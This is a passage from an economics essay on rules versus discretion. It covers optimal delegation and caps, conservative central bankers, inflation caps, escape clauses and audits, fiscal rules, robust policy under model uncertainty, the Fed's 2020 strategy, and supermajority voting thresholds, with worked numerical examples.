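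With a bias of 0.1, the density can therefore fall by up to about 10 per cent for each increase of 0.01 in θ, and with a bias of 0.3, by up to about 3 per cent. Any smooth density passes the test if the bias is small enough, which is why Alonso and Matouschek find that intervals are optimal when the two parties' preferences are closely enough aligned.

Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, extend the analysis beyond quadratic losses and add a test for agents above the cap. Suppose the planner permits one extra, higher action. The agent who is indifferent between this action and the cap has a need x halfway between the two, and everyone with greater need takes the extra action. The planner gains only if its preferred action for those agents is, on average, higher than x. A cap is optimal if this is not true for any x above the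 cap. In the quadratic example with evenly spread θ, the cap passes both tests, and it remains the best rule even if the planner can also demand wasteful paperwork for larger budgets.

When the tests fail, the best menu may have gaps. Suppose need is 1 in normal times and 2 in an emergency, and the bias is 0.3. The planner can permit only two budgets, 0.7 and 1.7. The agent wants 1 in normal times and 2 in an emergency, so it picks 0.7 in the first case and 1.7 in the second, which is exactly what the planner wants. An interval with a cap of 1.7 would let the agent take 1 in normal times. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives conditions under which menus that mix intervals with isolated actions are optimal, and mentions hospitals that make volunteers choose from preset shifts. All these results assume that the planner has a probability distribution for θ. *Delegation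 without Priors* (2026) finds that a planner without one may do best to randomise over menus.

Amador and Bagwell apply their theory to trade agreements. World Trade Organization members negotiate maximum tariffs, and many charge less than their maximum. In the model, a government learns how much political pressure its import-competing industry is exerting, then sets a tariff below the cap unless the pressure is strong. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate by Bouet and Laborde that world trade would fall by 9.9 per cent if the major economies raised their tariffs to the permitted maximum, so the unused freedom is large. The gap between actual and maximum tariffs fits the theory, but Horn, Maggi and Staiger derived the same gap from the cost of writing detailed agreements.

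A planner can also influence agents by controlling what they learn. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, prove that any problem of choosing an agent's menu can be converted into a problem of choosing its information, and vice versa, with the same solution, by swapping the roles of actions and facts. A cap corresponds to telling the agent the exact value of a fact if it is below a threshold, and otherwise only that it is above the threshold.

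Despite the equivalence, a planner can't necessarily substitute one method for the other with the same agent. Suppose an agent wants to match θ and learns only whether θ is above ⅓. The agent will choose ⅙ below that point and ⅔ above it. A fully informed agent with a menu of ⅙ and ⅔ would instead switch at their midpoint, 5/12.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use their result to study a regulator who does not know a monopolist's costs. If demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the regulator should cap the price and leave the firm free below the cap. The cap should be higher if the firm can shut down, because the public loses the whole benefit of the product when the firm closes but only part of it when the price is wrong. An agent who can quit should therefore get more freedom.

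### The conservative central banker

Matthew Canzoneri brought private information into the debate about monetary rules in 1985. In his model, the central bank forecasts the demand for money, and the public cannot tell afterwards whether high inflation came from a forecasting error or a deliberate surprise. Canzoneri accepted that a bank with no private information should have no discretion, which left open how much discretion to give a bank with private information.

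Kenneth Rogoff's answer, also from 1985, was to leave the bank free but appoint a governor who dislikes inflation more than society does. The earlier example with a varying benefit of surprise inflation shows why this works. That benefit, λ, is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and society's cost of inflation is π²/2. Suppose the governor acts as if the cost were a′ times as large, and therefore sets inflation at λ/a′. Society's average loss is then

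10/a′² − 4/a′.

The first term is the cost of inflation, and the second is the benefit of having more of it in the years when it is most useful. A governor who shares society's aims (a′ = 1) produces a loss of 6. One who cares only about inflation keeps it at zero and produces a loss of 0. The best governor has a′ = 5 and produces a loss of −0.4, with inflation of 0.4 per cent in low years and 1.2 per cent in high ones. Rogoff also concluded that the governor should be more averse to inflation than society, but not infinitely so.

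In this example, society does better by appointing a governor with different aims than by restricting the choices of one who shares its own. In a low year, a governor who shares society's aims already wants the 2 per cent inflation that society would like only in a high year, so no menu does better than fixing inflation at zero. The appointment reduces the temptation to inflate, but the government has to identify the right candidate and accept their decisions in years when it would like more inflation. The best contingent rule, which would need λ to be public, has a loss of −2, so the appointment achieves only a fifth of the possible gain over zero inflation.

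Carl Walsh showed in 1995 that if a central bank governor cares about pay, a suitable contract can achieve everything that full information and full commitment would. Such contracts are rare at best, and Persson and Tabellini list many reasons why they are difficult or impossible to put into practice.

### Inflation caps

In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003) assume instead that the governor shares society's aims, and ask what limits society should impose. In their main example, unemployment is U + πᵉ − π, where U is its natural rate, πᵉ is expected inflation and π is actual inflation. Society's loss is half the sum of squared unemployment and (π − θ)². Only the governor observes θ, the inflation rate that would be best if unemployment did not matter. Taking expectations as given, the governor wants inflation of (U + πᵉ + θ)/2. With full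 discretion, inflation averages U without lowering average unemployment, so U measures the strength of the temptation to inflate.

Athey and colleagues prove that the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, which tightens as U grows. To see how quickly, suppose θ is evenly spread between −4 and 4 per cent. The best cap works out at

3 − √(1 + 2U) per cent.

With no temptation, the cap is 2 per cent, which the bank never wants to exceed. When U is 1.5, the cap is 1 per cent and binds half the time. Average inflation is 0.5 per cent instead of 1.5, and society's loss is 3.0, compared with 3.6 under discretion and 3.8 under a zero-inflation rule. When U reaches 4, the cap is zero and binds every year, so the bank has no freedom left, like the official in the budget example once b reaches ½.

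Athey and colleagues find that this year's limits should not depend on what the bank did in the past, given a standard condition on the distribution of θ. Canzoneri had expected the best rule to be more complicated, with limits that did depend on the bank's past actions. Society could discourage false claims of need by threatening the bank with worse conditions later, but the bank shares society's aims, so whatever hurts the bank hurts society equally. However, Christopher Sleet found that if people later receive good information about what the bank knew, punishments based on that information can be worthwhile. The cap can also change with facts that everyone can see, which makes it resemble the inflation targets that many central banks follow.

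In simulations by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a central bank that cannot commit does much worse than one with an inflation target, and inflation overshoots for a long time after a permanent change that increases the bank's temptation.

History matters again in the New Keynesian model, where current inflation depends on the inflation people expect next. *The optimal degree of monetary discretion in a new Keynesian model* (Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara, 2018) gives the central bank private information in that setting. The best rule is a band for inflation whose upper and lower limits depend on the rate the bank promised in the previous period. At one promised rate, the bank would keep its promise on average even without limits, so society should impose none. The further the promise is from that rate, the more the bank gains by breaking it and the narrower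 the band should be. The lower limit stops the bank from undershooting promises of unusually high inflation.

After an extreme promise, the band may leave the bank no freedom, but this is temporary, and it never happens under the plan that is best from the start. Waki and colleagues find that the best fixed band in their model is so wide that it never binds, so it is useless. Their result differs from that of Athey and colleagues because the temptations differ. In Waki and colleagues' main example, the bank does not want output above its natural level, so its only temptation is to break last period's promise. A fixed cap would prevent the bank from using its information and would not address that temptation. Whether a constant limit helps therefore depends on whether the official is always tempted in the same direction.

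### Escape clauses and audits

A cap treats a severe emergency like a moderate one. Flood and Isard proposed in 1989 that a central bank follow a simple rule in normal times and depart from it in exceptional ones, with a penalty large enough to deter routine departures. Suppose λ is 2 in nine years out of ten and 10 in the remaining one, and the rule is zero inflation. The bank gains 2 by breaking the rule in a normal year and 50 in an emergency, so any penalty between those figures confines departures to emergencies. Excluding the penalty, society's average loss is then −2.2, compared with 0 if the bank never breaks the rule and 1.04 under discretion.

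The clause works because emergencies are rare and severe. If λ is equally likely to be 2 or 6, a penalty that allows departures only in high years produces a loss of 3, which is worse than having no escape clause. The bank chooses 6 per cent inflation whenever it escapes, and people expect 3 per cent every year. An escape clause also works only if somebody imposes the penalty.

Susanne Lohmann combined this idea with Rogoff's in 1992. In her model, the government appoints a conservative governor and can override the governor's decision, but it takes a loss if it does. In normal times, an override isn't worth that loss, so the governor follows their own judgement. In a severe shock, the governor sees that the government would step in and gives way just enough to prevent it. The government therefore gets more help in emergencies without having to override the governor.

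An audit can work better than an override because it reveals the facts, so the planner can require the efficient action instead of leaving the choice to the official. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, show that if audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The official either chooses an action below the threshold or requests an audit, and must then take the action the planner would choose with the same information.

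Suppose the agent's bias in the budget example grows with need, so the planner wants two-thirds of θ. With a constant bias, audits would either replace freedom completely or never be worth their cost. Without audits, the best cap is 0.5 and the loss is 0.0093. If an audit costs 0.01, the planner should lower the cap to 0.3 and offer audits to agents whose need is above 0.6. The loss falls to 0.006, including the cost of auditing 40 per cent of cases. The planner can set a much tighter cap because the agents with the greatest need are no longer bound by it.

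The planner also has to deter some honest agents from applying. An agent with a need of 0.5 would rather have the audited budget of 0.33 than the cap of 0.3, but the improvement isn't worth the cost of the audit to the planner. To deter such agents, the planner must treat applicants badly if their need turns out to be below 0.6. Halac and Yared find that when audits are more expensive, the planner may do better to audit only intermediate requests and allow some larger ones without an audit.

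### Rules when shocks persist

The number of countries with fiscal rules rose from 7 in 1990 to 80 in 2009, according to *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014). Some of these rules have formal escape clauses. France and Germany had no such clauses to use in 2003, and abandoned their rules for a time. Halac and Yared study a government that has the same present bias as the saver and learns privately each year whether the need for public spending is high or low. They compare the best rule a planner could fix for all time with the rule a planner would choose if it started again each year, before learning that year's need.

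If each year's need is independent of the last, the two rules are the same. But a war or recession may last several years, and then a government with high needs this year will probably have them next year too. In that case the best permanent rule discourages heavy spending this year with the strange threat that next year's rule will be too lax, even by the standards of the planner who wrote it.

A lax rule for next year deters false claims of need because it hurts a dishonest government more than an honest one. Both know that next year's government will be tempted to overspend. An honest government has high needs and expects them to stay high, so it loses little if the rule permits more spending. A government that has exaggerated its needs expects them to be low next year, when extra spending will do more harm.

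Changing next year's savings rule can hurt a government that lied about its needs this year much more than one that told the truth. Suppose needs are 2 or 3, the government discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, and needs stay the same from one year to the next with a probability of 0.8. In a three-period version of the model with a strong enough present bias, the best rule for the year after a report of high needs is to save 46.3 per cent of the remaining resources, whatever the government then reports. Lowering this to 45.3 per cent reduces an honest government's welfare by about 0.001 units, because a small move away from the best rate does little harm. It reduces a dishonest government's welfare by about 0.005 units, because that government would have wanted to save 48.7 per cent. The planner can use this difference to get governments with low needs to save more this year.

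But once next year arrives, the lax rule can no longer affect this year's spending, so a planner choosing again would go back to 46.3 per cent. The best permanent rule is therefore time-inconsistent, even though the planner has no present bias when choosing it. The central bank's promise to hold output down after a cost shock has the same problem. When needs are independent from year to year, laxity hurts honest and dishonest governments equally, so the threat has no effect and the planner has no reason to change the rule later. The same is true when needs never change.

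The permanent rule is also more complicated. How lax it should be after a year of high needs depends on needs in the year before that, because a planner that thought low needs were likely had more reason to deter exaggeration. A year of low needs restores full discipline. During a long run of high needs, the distortions alternate between larger and smaller, and the government can eventually reach the most debt it can repay. Halac and Yared also note that the planner could strengthen the deterrent by asking each government what its predecessor's needs really were, although their main results exclude this possibility.

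A legislature that can rewrite its fiscal rule before each budget cannot make the threat credible. Its best option is a debt limit that depends on the current debt and last year's needs. This limit is much simpler to write and check, but it does less to stop a government from exaggerating its needs.

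## The case for simple rules when the model may be wrong

The planners in the last two sections know how biased the agent is and how needs are distributed, and Woodford's central bank knows how the economy works. They are uncertain only about events, such as which shock will hit next. But a planner may also doubt its model. If the model is wrong, the rule that is best according to it may do badly, and a planner that has bound itself to the rule cannot correct the mistake.

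### Doing less

William Brainard analysed the simplest case in 1967. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by g points. An action of size a lowers it by ka on average, but the effect of each unit is uncertain, with variance s². The expected squared distance from the target is

(g − ka)² + s²a².

The first term is the average miss, which shrinks as the bank does more. The second is the unpredictability that the bank itself adds, which grows. The sum is smallest at

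a = kg/(k² + s²).

A bank that was sure of its effect would make the full response, g/k, so the uncertain bank should make only k²/(k² + s²) of that response. With k = 1 and s = 0.5, this is 80 per cent. If inflation is 2 points too high, the expected loss is 1 with the full response and 0.8 with the smaller one. Shocks that the bank cannot predict or influence are no reason for caution, because they add the same amount to the loss whatever the bank does.

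Blinder's version of the advice was to work out the right response while ignoring the uncertainty, and then do less. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), he thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result is not robust. One reason is that people may anticipate the caution. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) finds that a cautious central bank can end up doing just as much as a bolder one, with inflation further from its target.

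Suppose, for example, that a cost shock adds 2 points to inflation, and that inflation also rises one for one with the inflation firms expect. If firms know that the bank will offset only 80 per cent of the pressure, they expect inflation of 0.5 per cent. The total pressure is then 2.5 points, of which the bank offsets 2, leaving inflation of 0.5 per cent. A bank that firms trusted to offset everything would also offset 2 points, but would have no inflation on average. Its expected loss would be 1, compared with 1.25 for the cautious bank. Once firms expected no inflation, however, Brainard's reasons for caution would tempt the bank to offset only 1.6 points, for a loss of 0.8. The bank in this example therefore gains by committing in advance to offset the full amount.

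The argument for caution also depends on which part of the model is in doubt. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, shows that a central bank may need to act more strongly when it is unsure how persistent inflation is, while doubts about other parameters weaken its response. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to a 1979 paper by Roger Craine and lists later papers that confirm it in more complex models. Acting more strongly helps because any inflation left over this year makes next year's inflation harder to predict. Suppose a bank dislikes inflation this year, inflation next year and lost output equally. If it knows that half of this year's inflation will persist, it should remove 56 per cent of it now. If the persisting share is one half on average but has a standard deviation of 0.5, it should remove 60 per cent.

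### Planning against an opponent

Brainard's bank can attach probabilities to its possible errors. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a method called robust control for a planner that cannot. The planner imagines an opponent, called nature, that distorts the model in whatever way hurts the planner most but is penalized for each distortion. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes nature in such models as a way to express the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty, so the planner need not believe it has a real opponent.

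In a one-period version, inflation will be g if the bank does nothing. The bank removes a points of it at a cost of a² in lost output, and nature adds w points at a price of hw². The bank chooses a to minimise, and nature chooses w to maximise,

(g − a + w)² + a² − hw².

If h is above 1, nature's best choice is w = (g − a)/(h − 1). Substituting this gives

[h/(h − 1)](g − a)² + a².

The bank therefore behaves as if it trusted its model but disliked inflation h/(h − 1) times as much. When h is very high, the bank trusts its model almost completely and removes half of the inflation. It removes 60 per cent when h is 3 and two-thirds when h is 2. If h is below 1, nature can do unlimited damage and the method has no solution. In Hansen and Sargent's full version, the penalty for distorting the model depends on how easily a statistician could tell the distorted model from the original, so the planner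 guards mainly against errors that past data would not have exposed.

Distrust of its model makes this bank respond more strongly, whereas it made Brainard's respond less. A planner that knows only that its model may be wrong therefore can't tell in which direction to adjust its rule.

### Trying rules in rival models

Robust control also keeps the planner close to one model. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, cite Sargent's own warning that the distorted shocks still affect the economy exactly as they would in the original model. They therefore took three models that describe the US economy differently. In the first, households and firms base their decisions only on what they expect in the future. The second is a statistical model in which inflation and output depend only on their past values and past interest rates. The third mixes the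 two. They found the best rule for each model and then ran it in the other two.

The table gives the results for a central bank that cares equally about stable inflation and stable output, and half as much about avoiding jumps in interest rates. Each figure is the extra loss compared with the best rule for that model. For comparison, Levin and Williams calculate that the loss in the 1970s was about 125 per cent higher than in the 1990s.

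| Rule | Extra loss in the forward-looking model (%) | In the mixed model (%) | In the backward-looking model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the forward-looking model | 0 | 84 | Unstable |
| Best rule for the mixed model | 144 | 0 | 68 |
| Best rule for the backward-looking model | 49 | 32 | 0 |
| Simple rule tuned to the mixed model | 24 | 10 | 581 |
| Simple rule tuned to the average of all three | 26 | 15 | 12 |
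| Simple rule tuned to the worst case of the three | 27 | 10 | 89 |

The simple rules set the interest rate from its own last value, average inflation over the past year and the output gap. As the fourth row shows, a simple rule tuned to one model can fail in another as badly as a complicated one, or worse. The good results come from tuning the rule to all three models at once. Adding complexity to a rule tuned this way helps little, because the details that a longer rule can exploit differ from model to model and mostly cancel out. Doubling the number of coefficients from three to six left the average extra loss at 17 per cent.

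The failure comes mainly from the weight on last quarter's interest rate. In the forward-looking model, the best simple rule sets this weight at 1.5, so interest rates rise faster and faster for as long as inflation stays high. People in that model foresee this and adjust at once, so rates never have to rise far. In the backward-looking model, people don't look ahead, and policy takes several years to reach its full effect. Interest rates therefore keep climbing long after they should have stopped, and the swings grow without limit.

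This is a serious problem for Woodford's timeless rule, which also works through people's expectations. If people do not look ahead, a rule that relies heavily on their doing so may worsen outcomes by far more than the few per cent by which Dennis and Sauer found it could improve them.

A compromise is possible here because a bank that uses a weight of 0.6 does only slightly worse in the forward-looking model and avoids disaster in the backward-looking one. But if the bank cares about inflation and smooth interest rates and not about output, Levin and Williams find no rule that does well in all three models. The best compromise has an average extra loss of about 60 to 75 per cent. With these preferences, the best policy in the forward-looking models hardly responds to the output gap, while the backward-looking model requires a strong response because policy there affects inflation only through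 output.

Levin and Williams also tested their compromise rules in five models that they had not used to design them. With the preferences in the table, the extra loss ranged from 5 to 52 per cent, a performance they call reasonable but not stellar. John Taylor and Williams reviewed the wider literature in 2010 and concluded that simple rules are often more robust than fully optimal ones. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) cites a finding by Levin, Wieland and Williams that rules based on forecasts do not substantially outperform simple rules based on outcomes.

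*Realtime Model Uncertainty in the United States* follows successive versions of the Federal Reserve's own model from 1996 to 2003 and finds that the model's properties changed by surprisingly large amounts. It suggests that earlier findings about simple rules may have been too optimistic. Levin and Williams also assume that the bank never learns which model is right. A bank that could learn this, and was free to change its rule, would have less need for a compromise.

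### Objections to worst-case planning

The last row of the table shows the drawback of planning for the worst case. The mixed model is the most volatile of the three, so its losses are high under any rule, and a planner that minimises the largest loss attends mainly to that model. Moving from the average rule to the worst-case rule lowers the loss in the mixed model from 22.5 to 21.5, but raises it in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. Few planners would accept that exchange unless they thought the mixed model much more likely to be true.

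Sims objects on similar grounds in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*. Savage's axioms of rational choice require weighing outcomes by their probabilities, and he regards worst-case methods as appealing shortcuts rather than improvements on this. A worst-case rule is often also the best rule for some particular set of probabilities, so the planner can work out those probabilities and check whether it believes them. Kuester and Wieland (2005) did this in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area* and found that the beliefs needed to justify the worst-case policy put heavy weight on one model.

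A worst-case planner may also abandon its own plan. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider examined this problem in 2003, and an urn illustrates it. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody will draw a ball and say whether it is yellow. If it is, the planner wins a prize. If not, the planner can still win by betting correctly on red or black.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins with any ball that isn't red, so its chance of winning is two-thirds whatever the urn contains. A plan to bet on red might have a chance of only one-third, because there may be no yellow balls. The worst-case planner therefore plans to bet on black. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, it switches to red, because black cannot win if there are no black balls, whereas red has a chance of at least one-third.

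The agent's tastes have not changed, and what it learned was true. If it expects to switch, the plan it will carry out guarantees only a one-third chance instead of two-thirds, so it would give something up to bind itself or to avoid hearing the news. Bradley and Steele found that vague beliefs cause this kind of problem for Good's theorem.

To fix this, Epstein and Schneider require the set of possible beliefs to contain every combination of its parts. Here the planner would have to combine "there are no yellow balls" with "every ball that isn't yellow is red", which describes an urn with 90 red balls. It would then plan to bet on red from the start and never switch. But the planner knows that only 30 balls are red, so it becomes consistent by treating an urn it knows is impossible as possible, and it gives up the guaranteed two-thirds.

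### A cap drawn at random

Planners who set limits for officials face the same uncertainty about their models. In the quadratic budget example, a cap was the best rule because the agent's need, θ, was evenly spread. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) shows that the best rule can easily change when θ is distributed differently. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and θ is equally likely to be ½ or 1. As in the earlier example of normal times and emergencies, the planner loses nothing by permitting only the two budgets it wants, here 0.4 and 0.9. The best cap is 0.9, which lets an agent with low need take 0.5 instead of 0.4, for an average loss of 0.005. The pair of budgets also beats any cap if θ is spread smoothly over the whole range but concentrated enough near ½ and 1.

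Jia then considers a planner that knows only the average of θ and judges each rule by the worst distribution with that average. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the bias is 0.25. If the cap is 0.5 or more and θ is always 0.5, the cap never binds and the loss is 0.0625, the same as under full discretion. If the cap is 0.4 and θ is 0.4 five times out of six and 1 otherwise, the loss is 0.0725. In this case, no fixed cap can guarantee a better result than full discretion.

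The planner does better by announcing a lottery over caps, drawing one and telling the agent the result. With these numbers, the best lottery sets the cap at 0.75 half the time and at 0.25 about 7 per cent of the time. Otherwise the cap falls between the two, more often near 0.75. For any distribution of need with an average of 0.5, the expected loss is then at most 0.054, which is 14 per cent less than the best fixed cap guarantees. Jia proves that when the average need exceeds the bias, a random cap of this kind is the best possible rule, even among rules that randomise in more elaborate ways.

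Randomising helps more when the official's bias is larger. At the same average, it lowers the guaranteed loss by about 17 per cent (from 0.1375 to 0.114) when the bias is 0.4, but by less than 1 per cent when the bias is 0.1.

If the planner knows the distribution, a random cap does no better than the best fixed one, because its loss is an average of the losses from fixed caps. Randomising helps only if the planner judges rules by their worst case, so Sims's objection applies here too. The planner must also keep the cap it draws. If it draws a cap of 0.25, the worst-case loss from then on is about 0.156, and a planner free to choose again would switch to 0.5. Jia acknowledges that lotteries over legal limits are uncommon, and suggests that planners could get a similar effect with tiered approvals or randomised spending allowances. The proof also depends on quadratic losses and a bias that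 does not vary with need.

### The Federal Reserve's 2020 strategy

In 2020 the US Federal Reserve designed its strategy around one view of the economy. Inflation had run below its 2 per cent target for most of the previous decade. Interest rates were low and likely to hit zero often, and unemployment had fallen to 3.5 per cent before 2020 without setting off inflation. In August 2020 the Fed rewrote its Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy to suit these conditions. After inflation had been persistently below 2 per cent, the Fed would aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent for some time. It would also respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, rather than to "deviations" in either direction as before.

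Promising to make up for low inflation is a form of the commitment Woodford recommends when interest rates are stuck at zero. But the Fed's statement contained no promise to make up for high inflation. In September 2020 the Fed added that it would keep rates near zero until employment had reached its maximum and inflation had reached 2 per cent and was on course to exceed it moderately. Inflation passed 2 per cent in spring 2021, and the Fed first raised rates in March 2022. Inflation peaked at about 7 per cent in mid-2022.

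Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former vice chairman of the Fed, argued in 2023 that the new strategy contributed to this delay. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed throughout, said in August 2025 that the planned overshoot had proved irrelevant, because the inflation that arrived was neither intended nor moderate. Forecasts from the time partly support Powell. In June 2021 the median Fed policymaker expected inflation to return to 2.1 per cent in 2022, and a central bank with that forecast might have waited under almost any strategy. The Bank of England had made no promise to overshoot, yet it raised rates only three months before the Fed. British inflation reached 11 per cent, although higher energy prices hit Britain harder.

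The forecasts do not fully excuse the strategy, though. In its September 2020 guidance, the Fed committed to wait for full employment as well as inflation before first raising rates, even if a burst of inflation required it to act sooner. The 2020 strategy was a good rule for the economy of the 2010s, but it was flawed because it made no provision for a different one.

The revised statement of August 2025 drops the planned overshoot and the reference to shortfalls. It no longer treats the risk of interest rates near zero as a defining feature of the economy, and it describes the strategy as suited to a broad range of economic conditions. These changes moved the Fed towards the kind of rule that Levin and Williams favour, but with a drawback they would recognise. If inflation again falls persistently below target with interest rates at zero, the Fed will not have a standing promise to make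 up the difference.

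## The case for rules that can be changed at a price: constitutions

The Federal Reserve could rewrite its strategy in 2025 by a vote of its own policymakers. Most constitutions are harder to change, with requirements such as a two-thirds majority in parliament, a second vote after an election, or a referendum. Stricter requirements make it harder for a later majority to give in to temptation, but also to correct a mistake. A planner who writes an amendment rule is therefore choosing how tightly to bind later majorities.

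### The cost of a higher threshold

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, analyses how many people should have to agree to a group's decision. It considers a person who will have to live with the group's decisions and expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm other people's choices do to that person, and decision-making costs are the time and effort of taking part. External costs fall as more people have to agree. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they reach zero at unanimity, because nobody will accept a harm that they can veto. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* notes that decision-making costs are lowest under a dictator, who doesn't have to bargain with anyone. The best threshold minimises the sum of the two costs.

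Suppose a share m of the group must agree, external costs are 100(1 − m)² and decision-making costs are 50m². The sum is smallest when

200(1 − m) = 100m,

so the best threshold is two-thirds. The total cost is then 33, compared with 37.5 under simple majority and 50 under unanimity. If the possible harm doubles, the best threshold rises to 80 per cent. Nothing in the calculation gives 50 per cent a special status.

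Guttman (1998), as described in Messner and Polborn's *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (2008), points out that unanimity blocks many worthwhile projects that hurt a few people. If each winner gains as much as each loser loses, a project is worthwhile whenever the winners outnumber the losers, which is exactly when a simple majority votes for it. Anyone who wants a higher threshold therefore needs a reason to think that majorities tend to err in one direction.

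### Restraining bad leaders

One such reason is that leaders may abuse their power. In Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi (2002), in *Endogenous Political Institutions*, people choose a threshold before they know who will gain from future reforms. With probability p, the leader is good and proposes a reform that helps some people and hurts others. Otherwise the leader is bad and takes people's property. To win the vote, a bad leader has to spare as many people as the threshold requires, so a threshold of s leaves only a share 1 − s to rob. The best threshold is

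s = ½ + 2Ab(1 − p)/(pγl²).

Here b is the share of their wealth that victims lose, γ is the size of the reform's benefits, l is the spread of those benefits across people, and A measures uncertainty about how the whole population will feel about the reform. With A and b at 0.5 and γ and l at 1, the best threshold is 62.5 per cent if four leaders in five are good, and 83 per cent if only three in five are. If all leaders are good, a simple majority is best. If the formula gives a figure above one, the rule should be unanimity.

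More surprisingly, Aghion and colleagues find that a polarised society should have a lower threshold. When more people sit at the two extremes, a high threshold lets the committed opponents block too many good reforms. The effect is ambiguous if only the opponents' extreme grows.

### A committee as a conservative central banker

A high threshold can also help when leaders are honest but the best plan is time-inconsistent. In *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), Ernesto Dal Bó shows that a committee with the right voting procedure and threshold can resist the temptation to inflate and still respond to shocks. Dal Bó published a version of the argument in 2006.

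In the earlier inflation example, λ, the benefit of surprise inflation, is 2 in nine years out of ten and 10 in the remaining one. A rule could keep inflation at zero unless a committee votes to raise it to 3 per cent for the year. Each member's benefit is zλ per point of inflation, where z is spread evenly across members between 0 and 2. Inflation of 3 per cent causes everyone a loss of 4.5, and expectations are already fixed when the committee meets, so a member votes for it if 3zλ is more than 4.5. In a normal year 62.5 per cent of members vote for it, and in an emergency 92.5 per cent do.

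| Votes needed | When inflation rises to 3% | Expected inflation (%) | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Every year | 3 | 4.5 |
| Two-thirds | Emergencies only | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| Unanimity | Never | 0 | 0 |

The two-thirds rule blocks a change that most members want out of temptation, but allows one that almost everybody wants after a large shock. Nobody has to define an emergency in advance or verify one afterwards. But the rule works only if members disagree. In Kydland and Prescott's society of identical households, no threshold would make any difference because every vote would be unanimous.

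The committee can also raise inflation from zero in small steps, each needing approval. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 2 or 6. With a nine-tenths threshold, the committee stops at 0.4 per cent when λ is 2 and 1.2 per cent when it is 6, the same rates Rogoff's best conservative governor would choose. With a two-thirds threshold, it raises inflation much further, and society's loss is 1.8, more than if inflation had stayed at zero. The median member, whose z is 1, would choose the nine-tenths rule in advance. Dal Bó finds that a simple-majority vote on the committee's own rules produces the supermajority this member prefers, and offers this as an explanation of why constitutional reform usually requires a supermajority.

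A supermajority rule protects whatever policy is already in place, including a bad one. Suppose the 3 per cent inflation in the first example continued after an emergency until two-thirds of members voted to end it. It would never end, because only 37.5 per cent would vote for zero inflation in a normal year. Emergency measures under such a rule therefore need an expiry date.

### Voters who can wait

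Messner and Polborn find another reason for a high threshold when voters can approve an irreversible project now or reconsider it later. In their model, each voter has an even chance of benefiting in each of two periods. A benefit is worth 1, and everyone pays c per period, so the project is worthwhile if c is below ½. Voters know only whether they will benefit in the first period.

In a very large electorate, someone who would lose at first expects ½ − 2c from immediate approval. Under simple majority, a second vote would be equally likely to pass or fail, so waiting is worth half of ½ − c, and this voter supports the project now only if c is below one-sixth. Under a two-thirds rule, a second vote would almost certainly fail, so waiting is worth nothing and the voter supports the project if c is below a quarter. The higher threshold therefore leads some opponents of good projects to support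 them. It also makes those who benefit at first more cautious about bad projects, since the highest c they will accept falls from five-sixths to three-quarters.

If c is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the best threshold is between 63.6 per cent and two-thirds or, in a small group, the smallest possible majority above two-thirds. Messner and Polborn also find that society can be better off if it has to decide at once. The option to wait could never hurt the factory's owner, but a voter who waits may find that other people make the later choice.

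### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

People who live under a threshold can also vote to change it. In 2004 Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson called a voting rule self-stable if no alternative can win enough votes under the rule itself to replace it. Suppose 40 per cent of citizens prefer a threshold of 50 per cent, 30 per cent prefer 60 per cent and 30 per cent prefer 75 per cent, and each citizen likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite. The 50 per cent rule is not self-stable, because 60 per cent of citizens would vote to raise it to 60. The 60 per cent rule is self-stable. The 75 per cent rule is too, because the 70 per cent of citizens who would rather lower it to 60 are too few to change it.

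A rule's survival is therefore weak evidence that people want it. Barberà and Jackson also studied constitutions that have one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. If the citizens in the example needed a two-thirds majority to change their voting rule, they would keep simple majority for ordinary decisions even though 60 per cent of them want a stricter rule.

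### Binding later generations

In most of these models, people choose the rule without knowing whom it will favour, and then live under it themselves. Thomas Jefferson rejected the second assumption. In 1789 he asked James Madison whether "one generation of men has a right to bind another" (Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*), and answered that it does not. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. Enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right" (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Thomas Jefferson*). Jefferson did not think a power of repeal was enough, because factions and legislative hurdles can keep a law in force after the majority no longer wants it.

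Madison replied in 1790 that some debts are incurred mainly for the benefit of posterity, and that laws with a fixed expiry date would make property less secure as the date approached. His second point, that people would stop relying on a promise well before it ran out, is the one Kydland and Prescott later made about expectations.

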